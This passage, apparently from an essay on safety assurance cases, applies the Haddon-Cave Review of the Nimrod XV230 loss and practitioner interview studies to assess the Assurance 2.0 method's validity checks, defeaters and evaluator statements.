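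Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary, which calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

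BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings the company gave the impression that it had finished the task. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Review concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*).

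The Nimrod case predates Assurance 2.0, so it does not test it, but the rules of Assurance 2.0 can be applied to the same paperwork. The result depends on how the authors would have structured the argument. If each hazard had its own claim, the claim that H73 was under control would have had nothing beneath it, and the check would have marked both that claim and the top claim unsupported. If the argument had a single claim, "the team recorded and assessed the hazards", with the hazard log as evidence, the check would have passed because the log existed.

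Engineers do draw arguments in the second way. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, repeats a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly about diagrams that claim all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and then just refer the reader to the hazard log. A completeness rule like the one for ArduCopter could have caught the open entries in the Nimrod log, but it would have stopped reporting H73 once the ministry's team classed that hazard as "Tolerable". After that, only a person who understood the aircraft could have found the mistake.

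The Nimrod case also shows how work can be missed when several organisations share it, because neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ properly checked BAE Systems' work. Assurance 2.0 creates a similar but smaller handover at every item of evidence if a test team writes the measured claim and somebody else writes the upper block, which explains what the claim means. The test team may leave a gap in coverage for the upper block's author to deal with, while that author assumes the test team has already dealt with it. Both claims would still be true under the rules. A simple precaution would be to name one person responsible for each upper block.

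Auditors can also mistake the presence of documents for good work. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. A witness at an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had complained that auditors "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happens in practice. Haddon-Cave still thinks safety cases are invaluable when people use them properly. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed, and he recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

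### Would the authors' safeguards have helped?

Bloomfield and his co-authors do not expect the validity check alone to prevent such failures. They tell developers to look actively for defeaters, to support the side-claims about where evidence came from, and to have evaluators write their own statement at the end.

The search for defeaters addresses the right problem, which is that people can assume a system is safe without testing that belief. According to the Review, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A serious attempt to list the ways it could catch fire might have challenged that assumption. But the 2024 report on defeaters leaves the explanation of how to search for them systematically to a separate document. A team that believes its aircraft is safe could record a few easy doubts, refute them and stop.

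Provenance side-claims help with narrower problems, such as a report on the wrong build. They would not have helped with H73, where the hazard log was genuine but its contents were wrong.

The evaluators' statement, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "sentencing statement", seems the most useful of the three. In it, evaluators describe how they understand the system and its issues, assess the case, and state their decision on whether to deploy the system. An adviser who had read none of the Nimrod reports would have struggled to explain the aircraft's main fire risks in such a statement, and a reader might have noticed that the explanation was missing. Evaluators could still copy the developers' summary, so whoever receives the statement should question them about it.

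### What practitioners rely on

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They recruited participants through their professional networks and looked for a range of industries, of which cars, defence, aviation and rail were among the most common. On average, participants had 16 years' experience in assurance. Two analysts independently labelled the topics in each transcript, then met to discuss their differences. The participants described these ways of gaining confidence, among others:

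| Method | Participants who had used it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Peer or independent review | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Examining each reasoning step in turn | 5 |
| Numerical confidence, on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen of the 19 viewed numerical methods negatively, and only one viewed them positively. Some feared that managers would trust a number with no sound basis, whereas without a number they would have to look for other reasons for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby put soundness before numbers, which fits this attitude.

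The interviews also give some support to searching for defeaters. One participant's company had written safety cases for several releases of a product. When its engineers first deliberately looked for doubts, they found about 25 new problems, roughly half of which were hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and the benefit came from looking for doubts, which a team can do without separating validity from soundness.

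Other participants did not know when to stop looking for defeaters. Some worried that leaving resolved defeaters in the finished case would invite criticism from readers unfamiliar with the technique. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep refuted defeaters as commentary so that later reviewers do not have to investigate the same doubts again, but a company that fears criticism may prefer to delete them.

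Only five participants mentioned examining each reasoning step. This matters for Assurance 2.0 because its software counts a step as sound by default, even if no reviewer has considered it. One participant warned that looking at every decomposition can become labour-intensive. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 nodes. If such a case had 200 steps and each took half an hour to judge, one reviewer would need 100 hours.

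The default also puts the burden on the person who doubts a step. That person may be junior, short of time or reluctant to delay a project. Thirteen participants said the additional work was a barrier to assessing confidence, and seven mentioned problems with safety culture, such as treating the safety case as a hindrance. Bloomfield and colleagues rejected tick boxes, but a tick with a name and a date would record that somebody had examined the step, which the absence of a defeater does not. A tool could easily offer both ticks and defeaters.

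Reviewers may also read "valid" as approval, since in everyday English a valid argument is a good one. Specialists use the term differently too. Diemert and colleagues write in their survey of methods that Assurance 2.0 calls an argument valid if all its defeaters are resolved, which leaves out the requirement for evidence. The DeepMind reviewers listed doubts about the merit of evidence under "Logical validity". These examples show that the word causes confusion, but not that anyone has approved an unsafe system because of it. A message such as "complete, with no open objections" would be clearer.

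Diemert and colleagues report results about confidence in general, which do not show whether the separation itself helps. They also warn that their small sample, drawn largely from their own contacts, may not represent the profession. They summarise a 2018 study in which nine experts rated scale and managing change as the most serious challenges in using assurance cases. An automatic validity check should help with scale, but a presence rule that accepts last year's report does little to help manage change.

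### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Evidence is scarce for assurance cases in general, not only for Assurance 2.0. In 2020, Habli and colleagues found only weak evidence that safety cases are worth their cost. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. They describe reports of successful large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Sujan (2016) also cites studies that point to a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

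Controlled studies are difficult because companies seldom publish their safety cases, accidents are rare, and managers are reluctant to pay for the same assurance work twice. Projects also differ so much that their accident records are weak evidence of how well the method works. A study would have to test whether a safety case does more good than spending the same money on more testing or on compliance with a detailed standard.

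Habli and colleagues want researchers to explain how a method is supposed to improve safety and then test the intermediate steps. They sketch a study of aircraft software that compares a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents required by DO-178C. Researchers would first find out whether engineers understood the software's hazards better, then count safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might help with a new autonomous taxiing system but make little difference to familiar braking software, and that too much formality could make it harder for people to communicate.

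The separation would be easier to test than a whole method. Researchers could give reviewers the same case with several planted faults, such as a missing report, a report on the wrong build and a set of tests that was too easy. Half the reviewers would also receive the result of an automatic validity check. If the separation works as intended, that half should spend less time looking for missing documents and find more of the other faults. If they find fewer, seeing the case labelled "valid" may have made them less careful.
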